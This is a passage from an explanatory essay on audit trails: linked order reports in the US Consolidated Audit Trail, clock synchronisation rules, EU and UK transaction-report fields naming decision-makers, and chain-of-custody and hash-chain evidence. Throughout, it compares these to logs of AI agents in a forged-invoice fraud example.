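| 12 | East | Executes part | 1,000 | E78 | |
| 13 | East | Cancels the remainder | 1,500 | E78 | |

Two reports belong together if they share an order number or a hand-off number. Starting from the customer's order, A17 leads to H1 and H2. H1 leads to everything that happened at North. H2 leads to B55, and from there H3 and H4 lead to South and East. All thirteen reports get the same CAT-Order-ID, and a regulator can see that the customer bought 4,000 + 3,500 + 1,000 = 8,500 shares on three exchanges. (The report from Alder identifies the customer only by a code, because the SEC has had names and addresses removed from the CAT.)

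Now suppose Birch fails to send report 6. No other report contains both H2 and B55, so the chain breaks in two. Reports 1 to 5 show a customer who bought 4,000 shares and whose order for the other 6,000 went to Birch and can't be traced further. Reports 7 to 13 show Birch buying 4,500 shares for no apparent customer. The twelve remaining reports are accurate, and the total number of shares traded is right. But a regulator who wants to know whether this customer was pushing up the price would see fewer than half of the customer's purchases, and might suspect Birch of trading on its own behalf.

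A missing report does the most damage when it connects one firm's numbers to another's. If East had left out report 12 instead, the chain would have stayed whole. A regulator could have worked out from the other two reports that East executed 2,500 − 1,500 = 1,000 shares, though not the time or price. A typing error in one of these linking numbers has the same effect as a missing report, because software that looks for "H2" will not match it with "H-2".

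Small error rates also add up along a chain. If each hand-off has a probability p of failing to link, and failures are independent, then an order with k hand-offs comes through intact with probability

(1 − p)^k

The order in the table has four hand-offs. If 2% of hand-offs fail, the probability of an unbroken chain is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so roughly one such order in thirteen would have a break. Two per cent is a realistic figure. Before FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, it wanted CAT error rates of no more than 5% in the reports as first submitted and 2% after correction, sustained over 180 days. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a fault in one broker's software may break thousands of chains on the same day and leave everyone else's intact. That makes the fault easier to notice, but a regulator investigating that broker may have very little evidence.

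Unlike a log that only one party keeps, the daisy chain can also reveal some missing entries. If Birch fails to report, Alder's report still contains a hand-off number with no match, and FINRA CAT can ask both firms about it. A cryptographic seal on Birch's records would not reveal the gap. However, the customer does not report to the CAT, so if Alder ignored the customer's order and reported nothing, there would be no unmatched number. The software also cannot tell from a mismatch alone which firm made the mistake.

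The forged invoice case also involves hand-offs. If the giving and receiving agents both recorded a shared number for each assignment and each result, an investigator could trace the 48,000 euros back to the forged invoice and the finance officer's request. Alder and Birch are separate companies, each with a reason to keep the other from shifting blame onto it, but the same software, controlled by one company, would probably write both records of every hand-off between the agents. Shared numbers would still help catch accidental omissions, but they would be weak protection against a company that wanted to alter the records.

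Birch might also combine Alder's 6,000 shares with orders from two other customers and send the exchanges a single order for 20,000. The SEC notes that the definition of the CAT-Order-ID covers orders that result from such "aggregation or disaggregation". But if the exchanges execute only 12,000 of the 20,000 shares, the chain doesn't show how many belong to each customer. Birch has to decide how to divide them and report its decision separately. An agent that carries out several people's requests in one action would raise the same problem, and its log would need to record which part of the action it took for whom.

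### Putting events in order

Linked records show which events belong to the same order. Regulators depend on the reporting firms' clocks to compare the timing of events from different orders, and no two clocks agree exactly.

The rules therefore limit how far a firm's clock may drift from official time. In the United States, exchanges must stay within 100 microseconds (a tenth of a millisecond) of the time kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and brokers within 50 milliseconds. For orders handled manually, the limit is one second. The European Union's standard, RTS 25, took effect in 2018. It limited drift from Coordinated Universal Time to 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders and the fastest trading venues, one millisecond for most other electronic trading, and one second for trading by voice.

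Suppose two firms record events at times t₁ and t₂, and their clocks may be wrong by up to e₁ and e₂. The real interval between the events lies between

(t₂ − t₁) − (e₁ + e₂) and (t₂ − t₁) + (e₁ + e₂)

If the lower figure is negative, the event with the later timestamp may have happened first. A regulator can be sure of the order only if the timestamps differ by more than e₁ + e₂.

| Both events recorded by | Limit for each clock | Gap needed to be sure of the order |
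|---|---|---|
| US exchanges | 0.1 ms | more than 0.2 ms |
| US brokers | 50 ms | more than 100 ms |
| EU high-frequency traders | 0.1 ms | more than 0.2 ms |
| Other EU electronic traders | 1 ms | more than 2 ms |
| Manual or voice traders, US or EU | 1 s | more than 2 s |

A regulator might suspect Birch of buying shares for itself after learning of a large order at Alder. In this example, Alder's clock showed 14:45:13.020 when the order arrived, and Birch's showed 14:45:13.080 when it bought, 60 milliseconds later. If each clock could be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, the real interval was anywhere from −40 to +160 milliseconds, and Birch may have bought before the order arrived. With the European limit of one millisecond, the interval would be between 58 and 62 milliseconds, and Birch certainly bought after the order arrived. The regulator would still have to show that Birch knew about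 the order.

The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Spread evenly over 252 trading days of six and a half hours, that is about 26 million events per second, or 2.6 million in the 100 milliseconds within which two brokers' timestamps may be in the wrong order. The American limit for brokers looks loose at that volume, but tighter synchronisation costs money, and a small broker that sends a few hundred customer orders a day would gain little from it.

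The hand-off numbers make up for some of this. Birch cannot receive an order before Alder sends it, so the sequence of reports 5 and 6 in the table is certain whatever the clocks show. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described this principle in 1978 for any system of machines that exchange messages. A message is sent before it is received, and anything that leads up to the sending comes before anything that follows from the receipt. Linked reports can also expose a bad clock. If Alder records sending an order at 20 milliseconds past the second and Birch records receiving it at 15, Birch's clock must be at least 5 milliseconds behind Alder's. Accident investigators do something similar when they use radio calls to align two recordings, but a radio call reaches both recorders at practically the same moment, so it fixes the offset much more closely.

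Agents also exchange messages, so if a log records which message each action responded to, a reader can work out the order of most steps in a delegated task without precise clocks. Timestamps matter when two agents act on the same thing without communicating, for example if one changes a supplier's bank details while the other is preparing the payment.

### Fourteen years to build

The SEC adopted its rule for the CAT, Rule 613, in July 2012. It required the exchanges and FINRA to plan and build the database together, and the SEC approved their plan in November 2016. The exchanges chose Thesys Technologies as the contractor in 2017 but replaced it with FINRA in 2019 after repeated delays. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020. In July 2024, fourteen years after the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the system was fully in operation.

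The long delay had more to do with coordinating exchanges and brokers than with the idea of linking orders by shared numbers, which OATS already used in a more limited way. Competing exchanges had to agree on a design and a budget, and thousands of brokers had to change their software to report in the same format. An audit trail across firms is of limited use until nearly all of them take part, whereas a flight recorder works even if no other aircraft has one.

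The other difficulty was volume. The forecast in the 2016 plan was about 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. According to the SEC, the actual totals were 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total was more than ten times the forecast. Options account for much of the growth. Firms known as market makers continually publish prices at which they will buy or sell options, and revise these quotes whenever the underlying share price moves. The typical daily number of options quotes rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

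In 2016, the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, more than four times as much. During the year, the operators cut it to about $188 million, including $122 million for cloud hosting. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

The cost of handling each event fell, which these totals don't show. Cloud fees were $136 million in 2022, $128 million in 2023 and $135 million in 2024, according to figures from the exchanges that the SEC quotes. Dividing by the number of events gives about $1.25 per million events in 2022 and $0.88 in 2024, a drop of 30%. The original estimate was wrong mainly because the SEC did not foresee how many events there would be.

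The largest recent savings came from doing less with some of the data. In December 2024 the SEC dropped the requirement to link market makers' options quotes into order lifecycles. It also allowed the operators to move older working files to cheaper storage and delete old test data. The exchanges first estimated that these changes would save about $20 million in the first year, then raised the estimate to $30 million. They estimate that the amendment of March 2026, which also covers late records and a search tool for regulators, will save another $55 million to $73 million a year.

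Dropping links for options quotes is sensible if regulators seldom need to trace a quote through its life. The SEC made that decision after years of receiving the data, when it had some idea of what its staff used. Companies that deploy agents will face the same choice with much less experience. An agent can produce thousands of intermediate steps for each action that affects anyone, so the cost of linking them all may be hard to justify, but keeping only the final actions may lose the record of the hand-offs, as in the example of Birch's missing report.

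### Who pays, and who should be in charge

The exchanges and FINRA run the CAT jointly but do not bear the whole cost. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that split the cost of each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, and let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers as well. The American Securities Association, a trade group for regional financial firms, sued. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, annulled the order and sent it back to the SEC. The court held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass on their entire share, and should have updated its 2016 economic analysis because costs had risen so much.

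The ruling dealt with funding and left the database in operation. The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026, and opponents challenged it in the same court that month. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

In April 2026 the SEC published its concept release, a request for public comment that comes before any proposed rule. The SEC asked what regulatory purpose the CAT should serve and whether to change its scope, management, funding and security. It also asked about retiring systems that partly duplicate the CAT and about modifying or replacing the electronic blue sheets, which regulators still use. The CAT is now the only source of order-level data across US markets. FINRA has closed OATS, so if the SEC abolished the CAT without a replacement, regulators would have less order-level data than they had in 2010.

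Most of the large firms that replied wanted to keep the database but change who runs it. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers and banks, blames the current arrangement for "insular decision making and significant cost overruns". In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA asks the SEC to pay for the system through its own budget request to Congress. FINRA, the trading firm Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX also supported public funding, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Nasdaq and Cboe wanted all the exchanges to have equal access to the data. The firms had an obvious interest in moving the bill to taxpayers, but their complaint about management is reasonable, because under the current rules the SEC decides what the CAT must do and other organisations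 have to pay for it.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, accepted most of this. In August he told the exchanges that he had asked staff to draft a rule under which the SEC would take responsibility for the CAT while keeping the system's existing infrastructure and reporting formats. Atkins (2026) said in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027.

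The formal proposal followed on 20 November 2026. It would repeal Rule 613 and require the exchanges, FINRA and brokers to report substantially the same data to the SEC or an organisation of its choice. Congress would fund this through the SEC's annual budget. The proposal would also put clock rules into federal regulation, limiting drift to 50 milliseconds for most business clocks and one second for those used only for manual orders and for reports that allocate shares to customers. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. A regulator could then look up how far a clock had drifted on a particular day instead of assuming the maximum the rules allow.

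SIFMA and the American Securities Association welcomed the plan. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that it would cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million, nearly two-thirds of the 2026 budget. A change of management alone seems unlikely to save that much, since firms would still send almost the same data. Public funding would end the argument over how to divide the cost between exchanges and brokers, but Congress would have to renew the funding every year. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027, and the exchanges and FINRA continue to run the system in the meantime.

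## Transaction reports that name who or what decided

The thirteen reports in the Alder and Birch example show how a customer came to own 8,500 shares bought on three exchanges, but not who at Birch decided to send 3,500 shares to South and the rest to East, or whether a person made that choice. A record can link every step of a transaction to the others without attributing any step to the person or program that decided on it.

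A regulator who suspects insider dealing needs to know who decided on the trade, because a firm's name alone does not show which of its staff had the inside information. Since 2018, firms in the EU and the UK have had to identify the decision-maker in their routine report on each trade.

### Who reports, and what

The rules come from MiFID II, an EU directive on markets in financial instruments, and its accompanying regulation, MiFIR. Both began to apply on 3 January 2018, and the UK kept its own version when it left the EU. Article 26 of MiFIR, which ESMA (the European Securities and Markets Authority) reproduces in its online rulebook, requires an investment firm that executes a trade to send a transaction report to its national regulator by the close of the next working day. The firm can send the report itself or through an approved reporting company or the trading venue. Venues must also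 report trades by members that the regulation does not cover, such as many foreign firms.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016), known as RTS 22, which defines "execution" broadly. A firm executes a trade if it passes on a client's order, trades with its own money or chooses investments for a client, provided a trade results. Several firms in a chain may therefore report the same purchase. A firm that passes an order on can leave the reporting to the next firm, but only if it gives the next firm a set list of details and that firm agrees to report the trade or pass the details on again.

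Each report has up to 65 fields. They identify the firm, the buyer and the seller, anyone who decided on behalf of either, the instrument, the time, price, quantity and venue, and the person or algorithm responsible within the firm. The rest are mostly flags, such as those for short sales.

These reports don't link the stages of an order as well as the Consolidated Audit Trail does. They cover only completed trades, and no common identifier follows an order through every firm. A venue gives the buying and selling firms a shared code for each trade, so a regulator can match the two sides, but the code does not link back to the brokers who handled the order earlier.

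### The fields for decisions

RTS 22 has separate fields for three kinds of decision. Fields 12 to 15 identify a buyer's decision maker, someone other than the buyer who had the power to decide for them, and fields 21 to 24 do the same for a seller. Field 57, "investment decision within firm", identifies the person or algorithm inside the reporting firm that chose what to buy or sell. Field 59, "execution within firm", identifies the person or algorithm that chose the venue, the next broker or other conditions of the order. The table shows how a firm would fill in these fields for some common purchases.

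| Who decided | Buyer's decision maker (12) | Investment decision (57) | Execution (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client chose the share and the firm's trader chose the exchange | blank | blank | trader's code |
| A relative with power of attorney chose the share and the firm's algorithm chose the exchange | relative's code | blank | algorithm's code |
| The firm's portfolio manager chose the share for a client and an algorithm chose the exchange | firm's code | manager's code | algorithm's code |
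| The firm's algorithms did both with the firm's own money | blank | algorithm's code | algorithm's code |
| The client sent the order straight to the exchange through the firm's connection | blank | blank | NORE |

NORE means that nobody within the firm was responsible. The code is useful because a blank field could also mean that somebody forgot to fill it in.

A person's code consists of two letters for their nationality followed by a national identifier, such as a passport or tax number. RTS 22 ranks the identifiers for each country, and the firm must use the highest-ranking one the person has. Where the ranking leads to no such number, the firm combines the date of birth with the first five letters of the first name and of the surname. It drops accents and pads names shorter than five letters with "#". A Frenchwoman named Léa Martin, born on 9 April 1986, would be FR19860409LEA##MARTI.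 A Frenchwoman named Léa Martinez born on the same day would have the same code, though the two are unlikely to work at the same firm.

Firms create the codes that identify their algorithms. Each code must be unique to the "set of code or trading strategy" that makes up the algorithm, whatever it trades. The firm has to use the code consistently and can never give it to another algorithm. These conditions let a regulator collect every trade by one algorithm. But RTS 22 refers to "the algorithm or version of the algorithm" without defining how large a change makes a new version. If a firm keeps the same identifying code through ten updates, a regulator cannot tell from the reports which version made a trade.

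### Choosing one name

Fields 57 and 59 each hold a single code. When several people in a firm make an investment decision, the firm must name the one with "primary responsibility", using criteria it set beforehand. The same applies to execution, where the firm may have to choose among people, algorithms or both.

The regulation leaves the criteria for choosing whom to name to the firm. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has added guidance in new rules that take effect in April 2028. Under the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), the person named should have some practical involvement in the decisions, and a senior manager who rarely deals with individual trades may not be appropriate. This discourages a firm from naming its head of trading in every report, which wouldn't help an investigator find someone who remembers the trade.

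### A trade with two algorithms

Suppose Léa Martin gives a firm called Elm discretion to manage her savings. One of Elm's algorithms, PICK07, decides to buy 200 shares in a company for her. Another, ROUTE12, chooses the exchange and sends the order. The exchange is anonymous and a clearing house stands between buyer and seller, so Elm enters the clearing house as the seller. Legal entities have a 20-character code, the legal entity identifier (LEI). Apart from the time, price and other details of the trade, Elm's report contains this:

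| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| 4: Firm executing the trade | Elm's LEI |
| 7: Buyer | FR19860409LEA##MARTI |
| 9 to 11: Buyer's names and date of birth | Léa, Martin, 9 April 1986 |
| 12: Buyer's decision maker | Elm's LEI |
| 16: Seller | clearing house's LEI |
| 57: Investment decision within firm | PICK07 |
| 59: Execution within firm | ROUTE12 |

A regulator can see that Elm chose the share for Martin, and that Elm reports that one algorithm chose the share and another chose the exchange. If the company that issued the share announces a takeover the next day, the regulator can look up what else PICK07 bought that week, for any client. A burst of purchases in this one company might suggest that somebody had given the algorithm inside information, while steady buying across hundreds of companies would point to an ordinary strategy.

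However, Martin is the only person the report identifies, and she had no part in choosing the share. The report does not identify who wrote PICK07, set its limits, approved its use or switched it on that morning. It also omits the data the algorithm used and the terms of Martin's agreement with Elm, so a regulator cannot tell from the report whether she had allowed purchases of this kind. The finance officer's request in the forged invoice case left a similar doubt about what it allowed.

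### From an algorithm's code to its staff

The recitals to RTS 22 justify these fields on the grounds that people or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse". An algorithm can be responsible only in the sense that it caused the trade. It cannot pay a fine or answer questions at a hearing, so a regulator who has traced a trade to PICK07 still needs to find the people behind it.

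A separate regulation on algorithmic trading, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), or RTS 6, makes that possible. A person designated by senior management must authorise each algorithm before the firm uses it, and again before any substantial update. Someone designated by senior management must also review material changes to the live trading environment, and the firm must tell the traders in charge of an algorithm when its systems change. *General Organisational Requirements*, an earlier chapter, requires that compliance staff be able to contact the people responsible for each algorithm at all times.

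Elm should therefore be able to say who approved PICK07 and who is in charge of it. But Elm keeps that information itself, and RTS 22's three conditions for an algorithm's code don't require a link to anyone's name. The regulator has to ask Elm, and the quality of the answer will depend on Elm's internal records.

Trading venues also keep records of orders under another standard, RTS 24. Each entry has separate fields for the investment decision and the execution, which use the same codes as the transaction reports. The UK version requires venues to keep these records for at least five years and to include details that link each order to any resulting trade. These records matter most for conduct such as Sarao's in the futures market. If PICK07 and ROUTE12 placed and withdrew thousands of orders, none would appear in the transaction reports, but the exchange would have a record of each order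 with both codes.

### Errors and fines

RTS 22 requires firms to regularly compare their trading records with samples of the reports that the regulator received, and to tell the regulator promptly about errors and omissions. This comparison can catch a code that went wrong between the trading desk and the regulator, but not a decision that the desk itself attributed to the wrong person, because both records will contain the same error.

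Published figures on quality mostly concern linkage. *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), the FCA's policy statement on the new UK rules, reports how often the venue's shared code, which is supposed to join the records of a trade, matched. The rate was 83% in a sample from the second quarter of 2025 and 87% a year later, so the code still failed to join the records in about one case in eight. The FCA attributes the failures to venues that supply the code inconsistently and firms that copy it wrongly, and says the errors are concentrated in a subset of firms.

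The FCA reports a problem with the names of decision-makers that venues supply for members outside the regime. A venue does not supervise a foreign firm's traders and can do little to check which of them made a decision, so these entries are prone to error. Firms supervise their own staff, so the names they report should be more accurate, although the FCA's matching rate does not measure this.

Regulators can detect some false attributions from the reports alone. If one trader's code appeared on 40,000 investment decisions in an eight-hour day, the trader would have had to make more than one per second, so an algorithm probably made them and the firm attributed them to the wrong source. It is much harder to spot a human decision attributed to an algorithm, because an algorithm that makes only a few trades is not unusual.

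The largest fines in the UK came under the rules that preceded MiFIR. In March 2019 the FCA fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million and UBS £27.6 million for errors that together affected more than 350 million reports over almost ten years. In July 2025 it fined a much smaller firm, Sigma Broking, about £1.1 million for incomplete or inaccurate reports on more than 900,000 trades over five years. The FCA imposed these fines for failures across whole reporting systems, so they are little evidence of how often firms name the wrong decision maker. But they show that errors can continue for years while a regulator receives the reports every day.

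### What the reforms keep and cut

The UK and the EU both want to make reporting cheaper. The UK has gone further so far, with rules that will cut the number of fields from 65 to 52 on 3 April 2028. The FCA (2026) expects the annual cost to firms to fall from £493 million to about £385 million. Most of the deleted fields, such as the flag for short sales, duplicate information available elsewhere or are of little use to the regulator. Foreign exchange derivatives will leave the regime because the FCA considers the data it gets under a separate derivatives law more reliable.

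The new rules keep the fields for the investment decision and the execution but renumber them 51 and 52. For field 52, they define an algorithm as any system that automatically executes transactions without human intervention, which would include an AI agent that placed orders by itself. A firm that lets clients trade through its connection to an exchange will enter a new code, DEAU, instead of the vaguer NORE.

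Under other changes, fewer reports will identify who made a decision. When a venue reports for a member outside the regime and a person made the decision, it will enter the code NPEX instead of identifying them. The FCA thought the requirement to hand over personal details might be discouraging foreign firms from trading in the UK. When it needs a name, it plans to ask the firm or another public authority. Venues must still supply codes for these members' algorithms, so the FCA will be able to follow a foreign firm's algorithm from one trade to the next, but not the firm's traders. Some respondents wanted venues to stop collecting names for any orders. The FCA refused because it uses those names to connect orders with transaction reports.

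The new list also drops the fields for the country of the branch that supervises each decision maker. A regulator could use those fields to see where to look for the supervisor, though they did not include the supervisor's name.

A less obvious loss of information occurs when a firm leaves the reporting to the next firm in the chain. It must now pass on ten items, including the code of the person or algorithm responsible for its investment decision. From 2028 it will have to pass on only four: the client, anyone who decided on the client's behalf, the capacity in which the firm traded, and the firm's own LEI. If Elm sent Martin's order to a broker under the new rules, the broker's report would show that Elm decided for her, but Elm would not have to pass on the code PICK07. Few firms are likely to be affected at first. Only 138 acted as the receiving firm in 2025, and most of those who replied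 to the FCA's consultation called the new arrangement unworkable. But the FCA hopes more firms will use it. If they do, more reports will identify the company that made a decision without identifying the person or algorithm responsible within it.

The EU fields have not changed since 2018. The EU amended Article 26 in 2024, but according to ESMA's rulebook, the amendments apply only once a revised RTS 22 does. In June 2025 ESMA decided not to propose one, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). ESMA preferred to review all financial reporting, because firms send overlapping data under separate laws on trading, derivatives and securities lending. That review ended in July 2026 with a proposal that firms report each transaction once. Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* gives the second half of 2031 as the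 earliest likely date for the change and up to €1 billion a year as the long-run saving. ESMA (2026) acknowledges that the plan still needs legislation, so the current EU fields will probably remain in use for several more years.

### One name for a shared decision

The field has room for only one code, but many decisions involve several people. Suppose Elm's investment committee votes three to two to buy a company's shares. Depending on its criteria, Elm might report the code of the chair, the member who proposed the purchase or the portfolio's manager. If the proposer had inside information but Elm reported the chair, a search for the proposer's code will miss the trade, while a search for the chair's code will return a long list of purchases that other people suggested. Another firm with an identical committee might have chosen different criteria, so the code in this field could mean different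 things at the two firms.

One advantage of the rule is that it makes the firm settle who is mainly responsible before anything goes wrong. After a suspicious trade, all five members have a reason to blame someone else, and the firm has a reason to pick whoever is least valuable to it. Criteria written in advance make both harder, because a regulator can check whether the person named in the report is the one the criteria required. The regulator also has someone to question on the first day. The name does not decide who is legally liable, and an investigator can still interview the other four.

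I find no difficulty in that defence where the candidates are people, provided that the criteria bear some relation to who really decides.

It is weaker when one of the candidates is an algorithm. RTS 22 allows a firm to decide in advance that an algorithm is primarily responsible for execution even when a trader is involved, and the report then names nobody who could answer for the result. Its rule on primary responsibility for investment decisions covers only decisions made by more than one person, not those made by a manager and an algorithm together.

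The UK's new rule covers that case, but its wording is inconsistent. It requires the firm to determine "the person" with primary responsibility, while the matching entry for order records refers to "the person or algorithm". If the FCA means that a person must always take precedence over an algorithm, firms will name whoever approved the algorithm's proposal, however briefly they considered it. A manager who accepts 200 proposals an hour has 18 seconds for each. Naming that manager as the decision maker would be formally accurate, but it could make the manager a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame in place of whoever designed the process.

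The guidance on practical involvement adds to this risk because it directs firms towards naming the people closest to each trade, who make the best witnesses, rather than the executives who chose to rely on the algorithm. In the UK, a separate regime holds senior managers to account for the parts of a business they run, so transaction reports don't also need to serve that purpose.

Each firm could file a list that pairs every algorithm's code with the person in charge of it, and update the list when either changes. This would be cheaper than listing everyone who took part in each decision, which would add to a cost that regulators are trying to cut. A firm has far fewer algorithms than trades, and RTS 6 already requires it to know who is in charge of each algorithm.

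## Chain of custody: showing that a record is genuine and unaltered

Brokers and investment firms send most of their reports to a regulator within a day or so, which leaves little time for tampering. Courts usually see evidence months or years after the event, when police officers, laboratory staff and lawyers may all have handled it, and the side presenting it wants to win the case. A custody record lets the court check what happened to the evidence in the meantime.

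### Bags, seals and signatures

Suppose police officers find a packet of white powder in a car. One of them photographs it where it lies, picks it up with clean gloves and puts it in its own bag. The officer closes the bag with tape that tears if anyone peels it back, signs across the tape, and writes a unique number, the place, the time and their name on the label. Everyone who later takes the bag signs a form with the time and reason, including the clerk who locks it in the store and the courier who drives it to the laboratory. The chemist cuts the bag open without breaking the officer's seal, weighs and tests the powder, puts it back and adds a second signed seal.

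The numbered label and signed seal make it hard to substitute another packet. Clean gloves and separate bags prevent contamination, for instance by powder from another case. If somebody opens the bag to alter the contents, the tape will show it, and the form narrows down who could have done it. The officer and the chemist also both weigh the contents, so if the officer recorded 14.2 grams and the chemist 9.6, somebody has to explain the difference.

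Careless or dishonest staff can make a chain of custody unreliable. In 2007 a judge in Belfast acquitted Sean Hoey of murdering 29 people in the Omagh bombing. The prosecution relied partly on traces of DNA on parts from related bombs, but police and laboratory staff had packed, labelled and stored the parts so badly that the judge could not exclude contamination. In Massachusetts the chemist Annie Dookhan took drug samples from a state laboratory's store without signing for them, and afterwards forged a colleague's initials in the register, which made it look complete. She also reported results of tests that she had not done. Courts dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases in 2017 because of her work.

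### What an American court requires

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that presents an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to these rules, describes this as a low standard. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine and leaves the final decision to the jury.

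The amount of custody evidence a party needs depends on how easily the item can be identified. A witness can identify a pistol by its serial number even if it spent a year in an unlocked drawer. Nobody can recognise a particular gram of white powder, so the prosecution has to account for where the powder has been.

The Supreme Court dealt with gaps in that account in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors had proved that some powder was cocaine with sworn certificates signed by other chemists at the state laboratory that employed Dookhan. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the defendant had a right to question the analysts in person. The dissenting justices feared that prosecutors would now have to call everyone who had touched a sample. The majority replied that prosecutors must establish the chain of custody but need not call everyone in it, since gaps "normally go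 to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility", quoting an earlier appeals court ruling. If a courier forgot to sign for the powder, for example, the jury can usually still hear about it, and the defence can ask where it was during the gap.

The company in the forged invoice case could probably get its agent log admitted by having an administrator explain how the software stores entries. The real supplier's lawyers could then ask the administrator who else had permission to edit those entries.

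### Exact copies

Anyone with access can alter a computer file without leaving a visible mark, which makes digital evidence easier to tamper with than a sealed bag. But an examiner can copy it perfectly and analyze only the copy. To copy a hard drive, the examiner connects it through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read the drive but not change it. Software then copies every bit, including what remains of deleted files, and computes a hash of the original and of the copy. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. If the two hashes match, the copy is almost certainly exact, and anyone who doubts it later can compute the hash again.

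SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Changing one comma in a long document changes about half of the bits. A hash function must also make it impractical to deliberately construct two different files with the same hash. Researchers did this in 2004 for an older function, MD5, and examiners have since moved away from relying on MD5 alone.

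A matching hash shows only that a record has not changed since someone computed the first hash. In the invoice case, the log sat on the company's servers for three weeks before anyone knew it mattered. If an examiner hashed the log on the day the supplier complained, the hash would reveal any later changes but none made during those three weeks.

ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline published in 2012, covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. Under the guideline, the custody record should give a unique identifier for each item, who had access to it, when and where, and who took it out of storage and why. If the examiner could not avoid changing the data, the record should also include the change, who was responsible and the justification. The guideline allows for such changes because examiners often have to copy data from a machine that is still running, since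 switching it off can destroy whatever is in its memory. A second examiner who repeats the copy an hour later will get different data and a different hash.

Companies tend to keep agent logs in a cloud service, so somebody will often collect them by running a query and exporting the results instead of seizing a drive. If the query returns the payment subagent's entries but not those of the subagent that read the invoice, the hash of the export will always match even though the most important evidence is missing. The custody record therefore needs to include the query.

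### Certificates in place of witnesses

Before December 2017, a party often had to bring a technician to court to explain how a copy had been made, even if nobody seriously doubted the copy. Two additions to Rule 902 now let a qualified person certify the record in writing instead, provided the other side gets notice and a fair chance to object. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which the person usually verifies by comparing hashes. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result, such as a server's list of connections.

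Even if the log is authentic, the court may exclude parts of it as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. American courts normally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records if someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event and the business made and kept such records as a regular practice. A court can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

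An agent log contains both human statements and machine output. The finance officer's request and the text of the forged invoice came from people, although the thief's claim that money was due is useful to the supplier because it was false. The bank's automatic reply came from a machine, and many American courts treat purely machine-generated output as outside the hearsay rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI output either, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The text of a reasoning trace would therefore lack one of the ordinary safeguards for human statements.

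The Supreme Court limited the business-records exception in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After a collision at a level crossing, a railway company took a statement from the train's driver, who died before the trial. The Court refused to treat the statement as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running the railway. By the same reasoning, a log that software writes while an agent works should be easier to admit than an explanation the company asks the model to write after a loss.

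### Three linked entries

A single hash can protect a finished file, but a log keeps growing. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries. Several proposed recorders for AI agents use hash chains.

The example below reduces each of three entries from the invoice run to the last four digits of a bank account, and uses a toy hash simple enough to check with a calculator. The rule is to write the previous hash in front of the four digits, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 000.

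| Entry | Event | Account ending | Number to divide | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice asks for payment to this account | 4471 | 0004471 | 483 |
| 2 | The supplier list gives this account | 2086 | 4832086 | 624 |
| 3 | The payment goes to this account | 4471 | 6244471 | 260 |

These entries embarrass the company because they show that the payment went ahead even though the account on the invoice differed from the one on the supplier list. Suppose an employee changes 2086 to 4471 in entry 2 so that the list seems to match the invoice. An auditor who recalculates the hash divides 4834471 by 997 and gets a remainder of 18, but the hash in the log is 624.

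The employee could replace 624 with 018. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would fail, because 0184471 gives a remainder of 26 and the log shows 260. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recompute every hash from the edited entry to the end.

The toy function is too weak for real use. It depends only on a remainder, so adding 997 to an account number leaves the hash unchanged, and the employee could change 2086 to 3083 without causing a mismatch. With a function such as SHA-256, finding such a substitute should be impractical.

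### What an intact chain can hide

The chain in the table protects whatever the software wrote, including its mistakes. If a fault had made the supplier lookup return the invoice's account number instead of the one on the list, entry 2 would have contained 4471 from the start. Its hash would have been 018, and every later check would have passed.

An event that the software never recorded leaves no trace either. For example, the bank's system might have sent a warning about the new account between entries 2 and 3, and the scaffolding code around the model might have discarded it. The software would still have computed entry 3's hash from entry 2's as usual. Deleting the warning from the log would have broken the chain, but in this case it was never logged.

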